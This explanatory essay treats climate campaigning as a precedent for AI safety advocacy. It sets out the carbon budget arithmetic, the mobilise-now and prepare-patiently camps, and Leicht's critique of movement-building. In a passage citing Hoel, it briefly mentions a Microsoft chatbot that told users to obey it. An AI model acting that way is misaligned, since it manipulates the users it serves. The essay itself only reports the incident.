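# The climate movement as a precedent for AI safety under a deadline

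## The climate movement and its shrinking carbon budget

The climate movement is a loose alliance of scientists, campaign groups, protesters, litigants and allied politicians who have pressed governments and companies since the 1980s to cut greenhouse gas emissions. It has no common leadership, and its parts often disagree about tactics, but all of them have limited time to prevent the outcome they fear. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, look to the movement as a precedent. They too want governments to act on a warning before the damage arrives, and many expect to have a few years rather than the decades climate campaigners had.

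Climate scientists can express their deadline in tonnes of carbon dioxide, because warming depends on how much of the gas humanity has emitted in total. Any temperature limit therefore implies a fixed quantity of emissions. The Global Carbon Project is an international team that tallies the world's emissions every year. Its *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) estimates that 150 billion tonnes remain before warming reaches 1.5°C, the stricter of the two limits in the 2015 Paris Agreement. At the present rate, the world will emit that much in under four years.

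### From Senate testimony to school strikes

Scientists understood how carbon dioxide warms the Earth long before anyone campaigned about climate change. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how a change in carbon dioxide would alter the Earth's temperature. Charles David Keeling began measuring the gas on Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958 and found it rising year after year. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. Few voters heard of these findings, though officials read them.

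On 23 June 1988, during a severe drought in the United States, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99 per cent certain the warming trend was not a natural fluctuation. His testimony made the front page of the *New York Times*. Within days, scientists and officials at a conference in Toronto proposed that the world cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent from the 1988 level by 2005, an early example of the movement's later habit of setting targets as a percentage and a date. By 2005, fossil emissions had instead risen by roughly a third.

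For the next twenty years, professional organisations did most of the climate campaigning. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and WWF had grown by campaigning on whaling, nuclear power and wildlife. In the late 1980s they took on climate, hired specialists and followed the United Nations talks from session to session. In 1989 they and several dozen other groups founded the Climate Action Network to coordinate their lobbying. They addressed ministers, civil servants and journalists, and asked their own supporters mainly for money and signatures.

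This approach lost some standing in 2009 and 2010, when a UN summit in Copenhagen ended without a binding treaty and a bill to cap American emissions died in the Senate. Newer groups put more effort into mobilising people, often against particular projects. 350.org, which the writer Bill McKibben founded with a group of students in 2008, fought the Keystone XL oil pipeline and pressed universities and pension funds to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. Its name refers to the 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide that Hansen had proposed as a safe upper limit. The air already held about 385 parts per million when the group began, and the Global Carbon Project expects 427.7 for 2026. Lawyers meanwhile took governments to court, and in 2019 the Urgenda Foundation won a case in which the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions faster.

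Mass protest came last. In August 2018 Greta Thunberg, then fifteen, sat down outside the Swedish parliament instead of going to school, and pupils in other countries copied her. Extinction Rebellion, a group that blocks roads and bridges to force attention, launched in London that October. In September 2019 the organisers of a week of strikes and marches counted more than seven million participants worldwide, though organisers tend to overcount. The Covid-19 pandemic stopped most street protests six months later, and when they resumed, smaller and more disruptive groups such as Just Stop Oil in Britain drew much of the press coverage.

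Emissions grew throughout this period. About 42 per cent of the carbon dioxide that people emitted between 1850 and 2019 dates from 1990 or later, according to the *Summary for Policymakers* of the 2023 synthesis report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Including emissions since 2019, nearly half of the total dates from the movement's lifetime.

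### How a carbon budget works

Carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere, while many other pollutants leave it fairly soon after the source stops. Rain washes out sulphur dioxide within days, and methane breaks down in about a decade, so their effect depends largely on the current rate of emissions. Friedlingstein (2026), who leads the Global Carbon Project's annual report, estimates that over the past decade the ocean absorbed 27 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions and the land absorbed 22 per cent. Much of the remainder stays in the atmosphere for centuries.

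A cut in emissions therefore slows the build-up of carbon dioxide without reversing it. Pandemic lockdowns reduced emissions in 2020, but the concentration of carbon dioxide kept rising that year with no detectable slowdown, according to the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* on the physical science (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021).

Two papers in *Nature* on 30 April 2009 turned this into a number that policymakers could use. In *Warming caused by cumulative carbon emissions towards the trillionth tonne*, Allen, Frame, Huntingford and colleagues (2009) ran simple climate models through many emission paths and found that peak warming depended on the total emitted and hardly at all on the timing or peak rate of emissions. A trillion tonnes of carbon, or 3.67 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, would most likely cause 2°C of warming from carbon dioxide alone, and humanity had already emitted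 about half of it. In the companion paper, Malte Meinshausen and colleagues calculated how much the world could emit between 2000 and 2050 at given odds of staying below 2°C, and found that burning the known, economically recoverable reserves of fossil fuel would exceed that amount. A press report that day, *Save 'trillionth tonne' warn Oxford scientists* (2009), concluded that slowing emissions would not prevent dangerous climate change unless the world also phased them out entirely.

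Warming rises in a nearly straight line with total emissions, partly because two physical effects happen to roughly cancel. Each extra tonne of carbon dioxide traps slightly less heat than the last, because the gas already in the air absorbs much of the radiation at the relevant wavelengths. But as emissions continue, the ocean takes up a smaller share of the added carbon and heat. Allan and colleagues put the slope at 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. Because each further tonne adds warming, temperature stabilises, at any level, only when net emissions reach zero.

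The remaining carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming passes a chosen limit, at a stated probability. In words, the formula runs:

*Remaining budget = (temperature limit − warming so far − further warming from other pollutants − further warming after emissions stop) ÷ warming per tonne − allowance for feedbacks − emissions since the reference date*

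"Other pollutants" covers methane and nitrous oxide, as well as the loss of cooling from sulphur particles. These particles form when coal and oil are burned, and they offset part of the warming by reflecting sunlight. As countries clean up their air, this cooling effect shrinks. The best estimate for further warming after emissions stop is about zero, with wide uncertainty on both sides. Feedbacks are natural processes, such as thawing permafrost, that add carbon to the atmosphere as the planet warms.

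*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) publishes the inputs for its estimate of the remaining carbon budget, so anyone can repeat the calculation. Human-caused warming averaged 1.24°C over the decade 2016–2025, and adding an expected 0.10°C from other pollutants leaves 0.16°C below the 1.5°C limit. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO₂, that allows about 360 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of the decade. People had already emitted 213 billion tonnes of this by the end of 2025, and the feedbacks account for another 7 billion. These rounded inputs give about 136 billion tonnes, while the published figure is 130 billion for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C.

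### How many years are left

Dividing the carbon budget by current annual emissions gives the number of years until it runs out if emissions stay constant. Nobody expects emissions to stay constant and then stop overnight, so a calculation that assumes a gradual decline is more useful for policy. If emissions fall in a straight line from today's annual level E to zero over T years, their graph forms a triangle with height E and base T, and the total emitted is its area, ½ × E × T. Setting this total equal to the budget B gives T = 2B/E, so a steady decline to zero can take twice as long as the budget would last at constant emissions.

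The answers depend on each estimate's start date, which published figures often omit. The IPCC's 500 billion tonnes covers emissions from the beginning of 2020, and the 130 billion of Forster and colleagues covers emissions from the beginning of 2026. The Global Carbon Project's announcement gives no start date for its 150 billion, but the Japanese newspaper しんぶん赤旗 (Shimbun Akahata), in *「１．５度目標」守るには* (2026), reported it as the amount left from 2027. That matches the project's practice in the previous edition, *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026), which gave 170 billion tonnes from the beginning of 2026.

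| Estimate for 1.5°C, even odds | Counted from the start of | Budget (billion tonnes) | Yearly emissions (billion tonnes) | Years at constant emissions | Years on a straight line to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, Sixth Assessment | 2020 | 500 | about 40 | 12.5 | 25 |
| *Global Carbon Budget 2025* | 2026 | 170 | 42 | 4.0 | 8 |
| Forster and colleagues | 2026 | 130 | 42 | 3.1 | 6 |
| Global Carbon Project, November 2026 | 2027 | 150 | 43.3 | 3.5 | 7 |

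The estimates of 130 and 150 billion tonnes differ by 63 billion tonnes when both are measured from the start of 2027. Another 43 billion tonnes will have been emitted by then, which reduces the lower estimate to 87 billion. The difference equals nearly a year and a half of emissions, and probably arises because the Global Carbon Project averages two estimates. The IPCC's original budget, rolled forward to 2027, would be about 207 billion tonnes, and the mean of 207 and 87 is 147, close to the higher estimate of 150.

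Under the formula T = 2B/E, each year of unchanged emissions reduces B by E and so shortens the straight-line path to zero by two years. A government that started cutting emissions in 2020 had until about 2045 to reach zero. One that waited until 2026 had to reach zero by about 2039, six years sooner, even if estimates of the carbon budget had not changed.

The carbon budget estimated for 2026 is 370 billion tonnes below the IPCC's figure for 2020. Emissions account for only about 250 billion tonnes of the difference, and the remaining third comes from recalculation. Forster and colleagues trace most of that third to better models of sulphur and other particles, which removed around 100 billion tonnes because they imply that the particles are masking more warming. Higher recent temperatures removed a few tens of billions more.

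Recalculating the budget can also add time. Forster and colleagues had the same estimate, 130 billion tonnes, a year earlier, counting from the start of 2025. The world then emitted about 42 billion tonnes, and the estimate did not change. *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026), from Climate Change Tracker, a website that publishes the team's data, attributes this to a smaller rise in estimated human-caused warming than the scientists had expected, which largely offset the year's emissions. Such results are unsurprising because the team recalculates the budget each year from the latest warming estimate instead of subtracting the year's emissions from the previous budget. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, a year's emissions correspond to less than 0.02°C of warming. A revision of 0.02°C is therefore enough to cancel or double a year's change in the budget, though it is tiny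 compared with the likely range for human-caused warming over the past decade, 1.0 to 1.5°C.

A budget of 130 billion tonnes gives only even odds of staying within 1.5°C, so it is not a sharp limit. For an 83 per cent chance, the budget from the start of 2026 was 30 billion tonnes, less than the world emits in a year, and it has already run out. The spread comes from uncertainty about the slope used in the worked sum. With the other inputs unchanged, a slope of 0.63°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, the upper end of the IPCC's likely range, leaves about 34 billion tonnes, while 0.27°C, the lower end, leaves more than 370 billion.

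Those odds cover only the uncertainty in the slope. Emissions of other pollutants could raise or lower the budget by around 200 billion tonnes, which is more than all that remains. The central estimate assumes that methane emissions fall by about half between 2020 and 2050, and if they do not, the budget is smaller. Forster and colleagues find that once they include the other uncertainties, some of the budgets for a high chance of staying within a low warming limit are negative, meaning that past emissions have already committed the world to more warming than the limit allows.

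Temperature measurements provide a separate check on the budget. Human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and is rising by 0.27°C a decade, which would bring it to 1.5°C around 2030, about a year after the central budget runs out. The dates can differ because the budget allows for future warming from other pollutants, but they are close enough that the main conclusion does not depend on the method. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme called a temporary breach of 1.5°C "inevitable", as Carbon Brief reported in *UNEP: Opportunity has 'been lost'* (2026). The IPCC calls such a breach an overshoot if temperatures later return to the limit or below it, though some analysts also use the term for a permanent breach.

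The Global Carbon Project's *The Global Carbon Budget* (2025) put the remaining budget at 525 billion tonnes for a 1.7°C limit and 1,055 billion for 2°C. If emissions fell in a straight line from their 2025 level, they would have to reach zero in about 25 years to stay within the first budget and about 50 years to stay within the second. The timetable that would have held warming to 1.5°C if countries had begun in 2020 would hold it to about 1.7°C if they began now.

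### Emissions in 2026

The most encouraging sign for the movement is that emissions are growing more slowly. Total carbon dioxide emissions, from fossil fuels and changes in land use such as deforestation, grew by 1.7 per cent a year in the decade to 2015 and by 0.3 per cent a year in the decade to 2025. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now prevent about two thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause. Friedlingstein counts 59 economies that emitted less fossil carbon dioxide in 2025 than in 2019 while growing richer.

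The Global Carbon Project projects that fossil emissions will fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. This is hard to read as a turning point because most of the fall comes from oil, down 1.9 per cent after the conflict in Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and pushed up prices, while emissions from coal rose by 0.6 per cent. The total could also increase: Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range from a fall of 1.5 per cent to a rise of 0.6 per cent. Friedlingstein says it is too early to say that emissions have peaked.

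Fossil emissions are on course to fall by 0.9 per cent in China, which produces 32 per cent of the world's total, by 1.3 per cent in the United States and by 1.5 per cent in the European Union. India's are rising by 4.4 per cent, faster than their average over the past decade.

Total emissions are heading for a record 43.3 billion tonnes, up from 42.8 billion in 2025. The whole increase comes from land use, because a strong El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, has dried out South-East Asia and fed peat fires there. Carbon Brief calculates that the total would have fallen to about 42.6 billion tonnes if land-use emissions had stayed at their 2025 level. Land-use figures are much less certain than fossil ones, so one record year does not prove that the slowdown has ended. But even if emissions stayed flat, they would still use up the carbon budget at close to the record rate.

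Policy has not closed the gap either. The research group Climate Action Tracker projects in *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) that current policies will lead to 2.7°C of warming by 2100, slightly more than it projected a year earlier. To stay within the Global Carbon Project's budget on a straight-line path to zero, the world would have to cut its yearly emissions by about 6 billion tonnes in 2027 and by the same amount again every year until 2033. Fossil emissions are projected to fall by about 0.15 billion tonnes in 2026.

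## Two views that take climate as a guide: mobilise now, or prepare patiently

Hansen warned the Senate about global warming in 1988, and the world still emits carbon dioxide at close to a record rate. AI safety advocates who take the climate movement as their guide disagree about what to learn from this history. Some think climate campaigners should have put public pressure on governments decades earlier, and want AI advocates to start now. Others attribute cheap solar power and recent climate laws to decades of quiet preparation, and want AI advocates to prepare in the same way.

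### Mobilise now

No single author sets out the whole argument for mobilising. Assembled from several people, it runs:

1. Governments waited for scientific consensus and visible harm before they took climate change seriously, and lost decades.
2. AI is developing much faster, so a similar delay would use up the whole window, the period in which action can still prevent the outcome.
3. Politicians who accept the warnings about AI still do nothing, because no organised voters would reward them for acting.
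4. A crisis may suddenly make action possible, but only briefly, and only a movement that already exists can use the moment.

Therefore AI safety advocates should build public pressure now, before the harm is visible and before they have a detailed plan.

The comparison with climate comes mainly from Josephine Schwab, who leads a research team on AI governance at the non-profit Arcadia Impact. In *What AI governance can learn from climate*, she treats climate policy as three decades of practice with a danger whose effects appear only after the damage has begun. Climate change became politically unavoidable once people could see the harm, and by then governments had lost time they could not recover. Her counterexample is the ozone layer, where governments needed only two years after scientists accepted that it was thinning to negotiate the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts the chemicals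 responsible. Schwab expects governments to have years to respond to AI, rather than the decades they had for climate change. She concludes that uncertainty about the next generation of AI models is a reason for precaution.

Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, suggests that social movements may suit a technology that changes quickly and unpredictably. Its report *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) describes most AI safety advocacy as "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". The group's article in the magazine Waging Nonviolence, *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025), lists what a movement needs: a shared grievance, a trigger event, leaders with a story to tell, money and networks, and a political opening. AI lacked most of these in 2025. People enjoyed their chatbots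 more than they feared them, and no AI disaster had yet served as a trigger event, as Chernobyl did for the anti-nuclear movement. The article adds that a trigger event mostly amplifies an existing movement and seldom creates one, so the group does not advise waiting for a disaster.

PauseAI, a federation of volunteer groups in more than fifteen countries, makes the most detailed case for mobilising. It wants a binding treaty to halt the training of the most capable AI systems. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes imagine a policy expert who briefs a member of the European Parliament on catastrophic risk. The legislator more or less believes the briefing but does nothing. To act, she would have to fight an industry that her own government is courting for investment, and none of her voters has written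 to her about AI. If they had written steadily for six months, she could have defended a decision to act to her colleagues. She lacks a constituency, meaning voters organised visibly enough that politicians expect to gain or lose by how they treat an issue.

The story has a real counterpart in Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who agreed with PauseAI at its Brussels conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support. Her remark is thin evidence, because she is only one politician and asking for support is not a promise to act on it. A volunteer who co-founded PauseAI's Australian branch describes a similar experience in a comment under the essay. Public worry puts no pressure on legislators if people mention it only to pollsters, and when the volunteer first met a politician's staff, the staff claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI, although surveys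 showed that four fifths of people worried about it.

According to da Rui and Fournes, a treaty needs a visible public mandate, agreement among experts and other elites, political will in several major powers, a technical framework ready for use, and an organisation that can turn a sudden crisis into political action. PauseAI offers to work on the mandate, the political will and the readiness for a crisis, and leaves the rest to researchers and policy groups. Its crisis planning relies on an idea from the activist writers Mark and Paul Engler, who call a surge of participation far beyond a movement's regular membership a "moment of the whirlwind". Such a surge passes quickly, so a movement must already have trained organisers and lists of supporters. PauseAI has built a rapid-response system for these moments and by mid-2026 had used it once, when Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos.

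Three years earlier, in February 2023, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel had urged activism in *I am Bing, and I am evil*, an essay in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective. Microsoft had just released a chatbot that told users to obey it. Hoel asked his readers to imagine someone in 1970 fully convinced of the danger of climate change. This person would have had many good reasons to think countries would never cooperate, and no foolproof plan. "The correct move was activism", Hoel wrote, and he summed up what works for climate activists as "panic, lobbying, and outrage". He thought plans could come later, because they would depend on details of the technology that nobody could predict. He disliked the protest in which two young women threw soup at a van Gogh painting, but came to think that political will fades if nobody panics. He told readers to throw soup on OpenAI's doors, and in a footnote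 ruled out violence, which he said always backfires.

Hoel thought a movement could do without a plan at first, while da Rui and Fournes of PauseAI insist on a single clear demand. They chose a pause partly because opponents find it harder to capture a movement formed around one precise request.

The climate movement's history is the most serious difficulty for this view. Thirty years passed between Hansen's testimony and the school strikes, and Waging Nonviolence's article describes decades of grassroots work before 2018. If AI leaves only a few years, a movement that grows at the same pace will be too late. Social Change Lab replies that movements can snowball once conditions are right, as Greta Thunberg's did. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that attendance at the British group's protests has doubled about every seven months.

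About 300 people joined PauseAI's largest march, in London in February 2026. If attendance keeps doubling every seven months, a march would draw about 3,200 people after two years, 10,600 after three and 100,000 after nearly five. Da Rui and Fournes hope to reach critical mass in two to three years, so they need attendance to grow faster than that. They are counting on a sudden crisis, and on people who worry privately speaking up once others do. They also say that about 200 people apply to join PauseAI each month, but that it is short of money to train volunteers. Fournes is more than 80 per cent confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement within two years. This forecast should be treated with the caution due to any appeal for funds, since the essay is one, by an organisation that expected to run out of money in October 2026.

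A reader from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, doubted that politicians need a constituency, since the US government had banned Fable, an Anthropic model, without any visible group of voters asking it to. Fournes conceded that governments sometimes act without public pressure, and the essay itself notes that they agreed a moratorium on human cloning with little of it. He defended the narrower claim that a lasting treaty would restrain a powerful industry and what governments see as their interest in supremacy, so even sympathetic politicians would not hold to it unless someone pushed back against those interests. A ban imposed by one executive is less durable, because another can lift it overnight.

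The work of AI safety insiders has proved fragile in this way. The journalist Alys Key notes in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) that President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and that the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its AI Act. But if a few officials can impose a ban without voters behind them, as Fournes's reply allows, advocates with very little time may achieve more by persuading those officials than by organising the public. His answer works best for a policy that must survive several governments, such as a long pause.

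PauseAI's location also weakens its case. The United States and China are by far the most important countries for advanced AI, and the federation has no groups in either; PauseAI US is a separate organisation. One reader gave this as the main reason for not donating. Volunteers from Australia answered that their country trades heavily with China, has good relations with the United States, and could press both as part of a coalition. That is a plausible role for a middle power, but it adds a step between the voters PauseAI organises and the governments that must sign.

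An AI safety movement also has to choose its message. In March 2026 Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, human extinction motivated people least, scoring 14 out of 100. PauseAI has adapted, and its campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" starts with employment before moving on to catastrophe. This approach also has a risk. A sympathetic reader who attended the London march complained that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned extinction, and an Australian organiser estimates that half of the people who join care much more about other harms. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the political writer Anton Leicht argues more broadly that a popular movement cannot change its demands as fast as the technology requires.

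Schwab met a different complaint. A reader who works on climate enjoyed her essay but could not find lessons that would help the AI community do better than the climate community had. The parallels, this reader wrote, felt more like "negative updates" on how hard it is to act wisely when a problem moves fast and divides people politically. Schwab accepted that the essay was more diagnosis than advice, and proposed three actions:

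- Make specific capability benchmarks legally binding, so that a company may not deploy a model that crosses a threshold. She believes the Montreal Protocol worked because scientists gave politicians measurable indicators.
- Make it costly to leave or stay outside an AI treaty, for instance by restricting market access. The Montreal Protocol included trade measures against countries that did not sign, whereas a country can leave the Paris Agreement at no cost.
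- Run AI campaigns through political networks that already exist, because climate groups and others have spent decades earning trust and access to parliaments.

These are real proposals, though Schwab admits that benchmarks go out of date quickly as models improve. Two of the proposals concern what a treaty should contain, so they help only once governments are willing to negotiate one. The advice to borrow networks does address speed, since borrowing them is faster than building them. But it also supports much of the case for patience, because the networks are worth borrowing as a result of the decades other people spent on them.

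### Prepare patiently

Steve Newman, a software engineer who co-founded the company behind Google Docs, argued for patience in 2023, in *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, on his blog Second Thoughts. His reasoning runs:

1. In the 1970s climate change looked as overwhelming as AI risk does now, with no affordable solution and little political will.
2. Decades of work on organisations, political relationships, technology and public acceptance made large-scale action possible.
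3. AI risk resembles climate change closely enough for similar work to succeed.
4. The most serious risks from AI lie in the medium and long term, so there is time for this work.

Therefore advocates should not try to solve AI risk today. They should create the conditions in which governments can manage it later.

Technology matters most in Newman's account of climate. A solar panel in 1975 cost roughly 400 times as much as in 2023, and voters would never have accepted an order to switch to clean energy at that price. Once panels, batteries and electric motors were cheap and good, governments could require or subsidise them. He expects AI policy to follow the same order, starting with small things. For example, a government can make watermarking AI-generated content compulsory only after engineers invent a reliable way to do it.

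Newman's example of political preparation is the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, a US law offering clean energy tax credits worth between hundreds of billions of dollars and more than a trillion. He attributes its size to decades of work that kept climate in public view, and its careful drafting to organisations that had spent years developing policies and getting to know politicians, their staff, journalists and donors. Many of the policies were recent, but the organisations were much older. Congress cut many of the credits short in 2025, two years after he wrote, so this preparation did not protect the whole law.

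Public acceptance also took time. In 2021 General Motors announced a date for phasing out its petrol cars, which a campaigner in the 1970s would have thought impossible. Newman believes people reject an idea as outlandish if advocates push it too far too fast, so he recommends hopeful messages, small early victories and a broad alliance that includes people who fear spam or unemployment. His example of bad communication is a 2023 article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky wrote that countries should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large AI training runs. Newman accepts the logic but thinks the article would lose the average reader.

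He thinks the two problems are alike in two ways. Both produce many harms through one channel, greenhouse gases in one case and AI capability in the other, and both need government action up to the level of treaties. He expects AI safety to be cheaper, because nobody has to rebuild the world's power stations. He also thinks red tape helps AI safety by slowing AI down, whereas it now mostly obstructs clean energy. But in his view AI is harder in other respects, because nobody can measure its risk as a thermometer measures warming, it will probably move faster, and the worst outcome would be permanent.

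Newman lists one difference that weakens his argument more than he acknowledges. Clean energy spread partly because it became cheaper, which won over people who did not care about the climate. He doubts that safe AI will ever have such an advantage over unsafe AI, and suggests that nuclear weapons control may be a better model on this point. Without that advantage, patient work can still produce organisations, relationships and better safety techniques, but it may lack what did most to make climate policy affordable.

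A hostile reader disputed the history instead, arguing that impressive progress on climate came from obscure officials who approved subsidies for solar panels and then let the market work, while visible politics mostly did harm. If that is right, the lesson for AI is to fund technical work and worry less about campaigns and alliances.

Newman anticipated a stronger objection from impatient readers. He imagined Yudkowsky rolling his eyes and objecting that he had sounded the alarm for years and patience had achieved nothing. Newman replied that AI had suddenly become prominent, that many more people were paying attention to safety, and that climate activists must have felt just as discouraged in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s. This answers the discouragement well but not the worry about time, because the climate activists of the 1970s turned out to have fifty years to be proved right.

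People who have worked on climate raise the same worry. In *The current AI strategic landscape*, someone who has campaigned for lower emissions and greater economic equality describes AI as another contest between the public and experts on one side and companies and governments on the other. The campaigner says progress in such contests is slow at best, and doubts that AI leaves enough time for slow progress. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate communicator warns that AI safety advocates may have less time to learn from their own mistakes.

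Climate has a soft deadline because harm grows gradually after the date passes, so late action still helps. Newman thinks most AI risks work like this too, except for AI that escapes human control. That would be a hard deadline, after which nobody could prevent or repair the outcome. In a footnote he accepts that delaying such a catastrophe by a few years would not be a success, but argues that gathering resources and laying foundations is still the way to win. This holds only if the foundations are finished in time, which is the point in dispute. In 2023 he wrote that "the next few years" would bring disruptions society more or less knew how to handle, and more than three years have passed since then.

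### Where they agree and where they part

Both camps want advocates to build capacity before they know what they will use it for, and neither would advise an AI safety group to wait for a disaster before recruiting. Newman compares this to training for a race before learning the route, and urges people to start building organisations now. He also approvingly quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote that people who want coordination later should start coordinating now, even if it seems too early. Da Rui and Fournes say much the same about their chapters and volunteers.

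The two views disagree about whether time helps campaigners. In Newman's account of climate, it did once they were organised, because each year brought cheaper solar panels, more experienced organisations and a public more used to the idea. Da Rui and Fournes expect each year to make their task harder. Governments are building AI into public services and defence, which makes the companies that supply it harder to restrain, and those companies are gaining money and influence. If they are right, waiting hurts the campaign even when there is a long time left to act.

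They also disagree about what is lacking. Newman wanted organisations that could write good policy and earn politicians' trust, and asked readers to tell him of any. Three years later, da Rui and Fournes could name policy groups with serious proposals and clear briefings, but thought politicians lacked a reason to act on them. The dates may explain part of the disagreement. Advocates short of both proposals and public support in 2023 could sensibly have started with proposals, while a group that already has them by 2026 gains less from writing more.

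The two camps are not cleanly divided on tone. Hoel wanted panic, while Newman thought gloomy messages drive people away. PauseAI shares Hoel's urgency but tells its members to be peaceful, positive and focused on a solution. Its demand for a worldwide halt, however, is far more ambitious than the small early victories Newman recommends.

They disagree more sharply about the AI companies. Newman thought AI safety had an advantage over climate because many people in the AI industry admitted the danger and some supported efforts to reduce it. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who began his career in environmental policy, drew the opposite lesson from the oil companies. He told Key, for Transformer, that advocates should not trust the industry or let it "set the narrative", and that people who sort AI companies into good and bad overlook that all of them are in the same race.

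## Two views against copying it: movements get captured, and AI is a different problem

Newman and PauseAI disagree about pace and tone, but both want broad public support for AI safety. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks trying to build that support would do more harm than good. Other critics object to the precedent itself. If AI differs from climate change in the ways that mattered, the climate movement's record may be a poor guide to what would work or fail for AI safety.

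### Leicht's case against a movement

Leicht published *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025, when some AI safety organisations were turning from expert advice to public campaigning. He had no quarrel with public worry that arises by itself. His target was a movement that professionals set out to build, and he gave these reasons:

1. Useful AI policies keep changing as the technology changes, while a movement holds on to the demand it formed around.
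2. Nobody can see the risk of catastrophe falling, so a movement has no measure to keep it on course when its demands change.
3. More popular causes lie close by, and they will take over a movement that has lost direction.
4. Politicians discount support that looks manufactured, and will then discount genuine support as well.
5. The public will judge AI safety experts by the movement's worst behaviour.

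Therefore funders and expert organisations should keep away from movement-building and support narrow groups instead.

If campaigners had rallied people behind a halt at the level of GPT-4, or a fixed limit on the computing power used to train a model, they would have been defending an unworkable rule by 2025. Specialists can drop a proposal when the facts change, but supporters may see dropping it as betrayal. Leicht's example is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one demand. He argues that it could not have moved them on to another, as the UK Independence Party's weak results after the referendum suggest. Later events have weakened this example, because by 2025 the party's former leader, Nigel Farage, had gathered many of the same voters into Reform UK, which led national polls on a promise to cut immigration.

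The climate movement also changed its demands several times, from a 20 per cent cut in emissions to 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and then to stopping pipelines and selling fossil fuel shares. It held together partly because campaigners could justify each demand by the carbon dioxide it would keep out of the air. Leicht points to road safety, where campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone accepted road deaths as the measure of success. AI safety has no equivalent measure, and some apparent victories may be harmful. If new rules lead a company to keep a dangerous model for internal use, the public sees less of the danger, but the company can still lose control of the model or have it stolen.

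An AI safety movement risks being captured by the issues it uses to recruit people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children were the most effective at mobilising them, while existential risk was the least effective in every demographic group. A movement that recruits on jobs will contain many people who want something other than AI safety. Leicht told Jordan Schneider in *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* that someone afraid of unemployment would be content with a ban on deploying AI agents. Companies could still build more capable models for their own use under such a ban, which is what worries safety advocates most.

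Climate policy offers a partial example of a neighbouring cause's influence. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth campaigned against nuclear power before they took up climate, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, when coal still supplied about a quarter of its electricity. A government concerned only with emissions would have closed the coal plants first. The hostile reader of Newman's essay cited the reactor closures as proof that climate activists are not serious and claimed that Germany had simply switched from nuclear power to coal, but coal's share was falling too.

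Leicht's evidence on manufactured support is a July 2025 vote in which 99 US senators chose to remove a ban on state AI laws from a federal bill. He thinks they did so because opposition to the ban looked genuine. It came through populist figures such as the broadcaster Steve Bannon, and nobody could trace it to an AI safety donor. A politician who meets 5,000 angry voters cares less about their votes than about the wider public mood they may reveal, and learns nothing about that mood if an organisation has recruited and placed the voters.

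His last premise concerns the radical flank effect, in which more disruptive groups change support for moderate ones. Leicht accepts research suggesting that radicals can help moderates, provided the public can tell them apart. He doubts the public could do this in AI safety, where both would get money from the same few funders. He prefers groups with a narrow constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that made progress by working on laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

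### PauseAI's answers

Da Rui and Fournes say the pause is a tool and PauseAI would back a better one if it appeared. A general demand to halt the most capable systems also goes out of date more slowly than a numerical limit. But Leicht's claim is about the members, so the leaders' willingness to change course does not settle it. PauseAI recruits and trains people around the pause, and has not yet had to ask them to give it up.

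To guard against capture, it requires every national group to sign a charter and every member to sign a code of conduct, and the central organisation can withdraw a group's right to the name. Da Rui and Fournes therefore call capture "reversible by design". In mid-2026, however, the central organisation did not yet control all the websites and social media accounts it would need to enforce this. Even with that control, it could take back only the name and the accounts, and members would be free to leave. The experience of a volunteer from Australia is better evidence, since it suggests that members can spot the danger themselves. When the volunteer proposed guidelines for ethical investment in AI, a colleague with experience in climate advocacy warned within minutes that companies could set up a sham scheme, as they had with greenwashing.

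PauseAI also thinks other worries about AI can bring people into its movement. It organised its London march with groups that campaign on present-day harms. Da Rui and Fournes report that people who came because of those harms reached the demand for a pause on their own in the discussion afterwards. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. Neither fully answers Leicht's point, because people can agree on the word "pause" and still want to halt different things.

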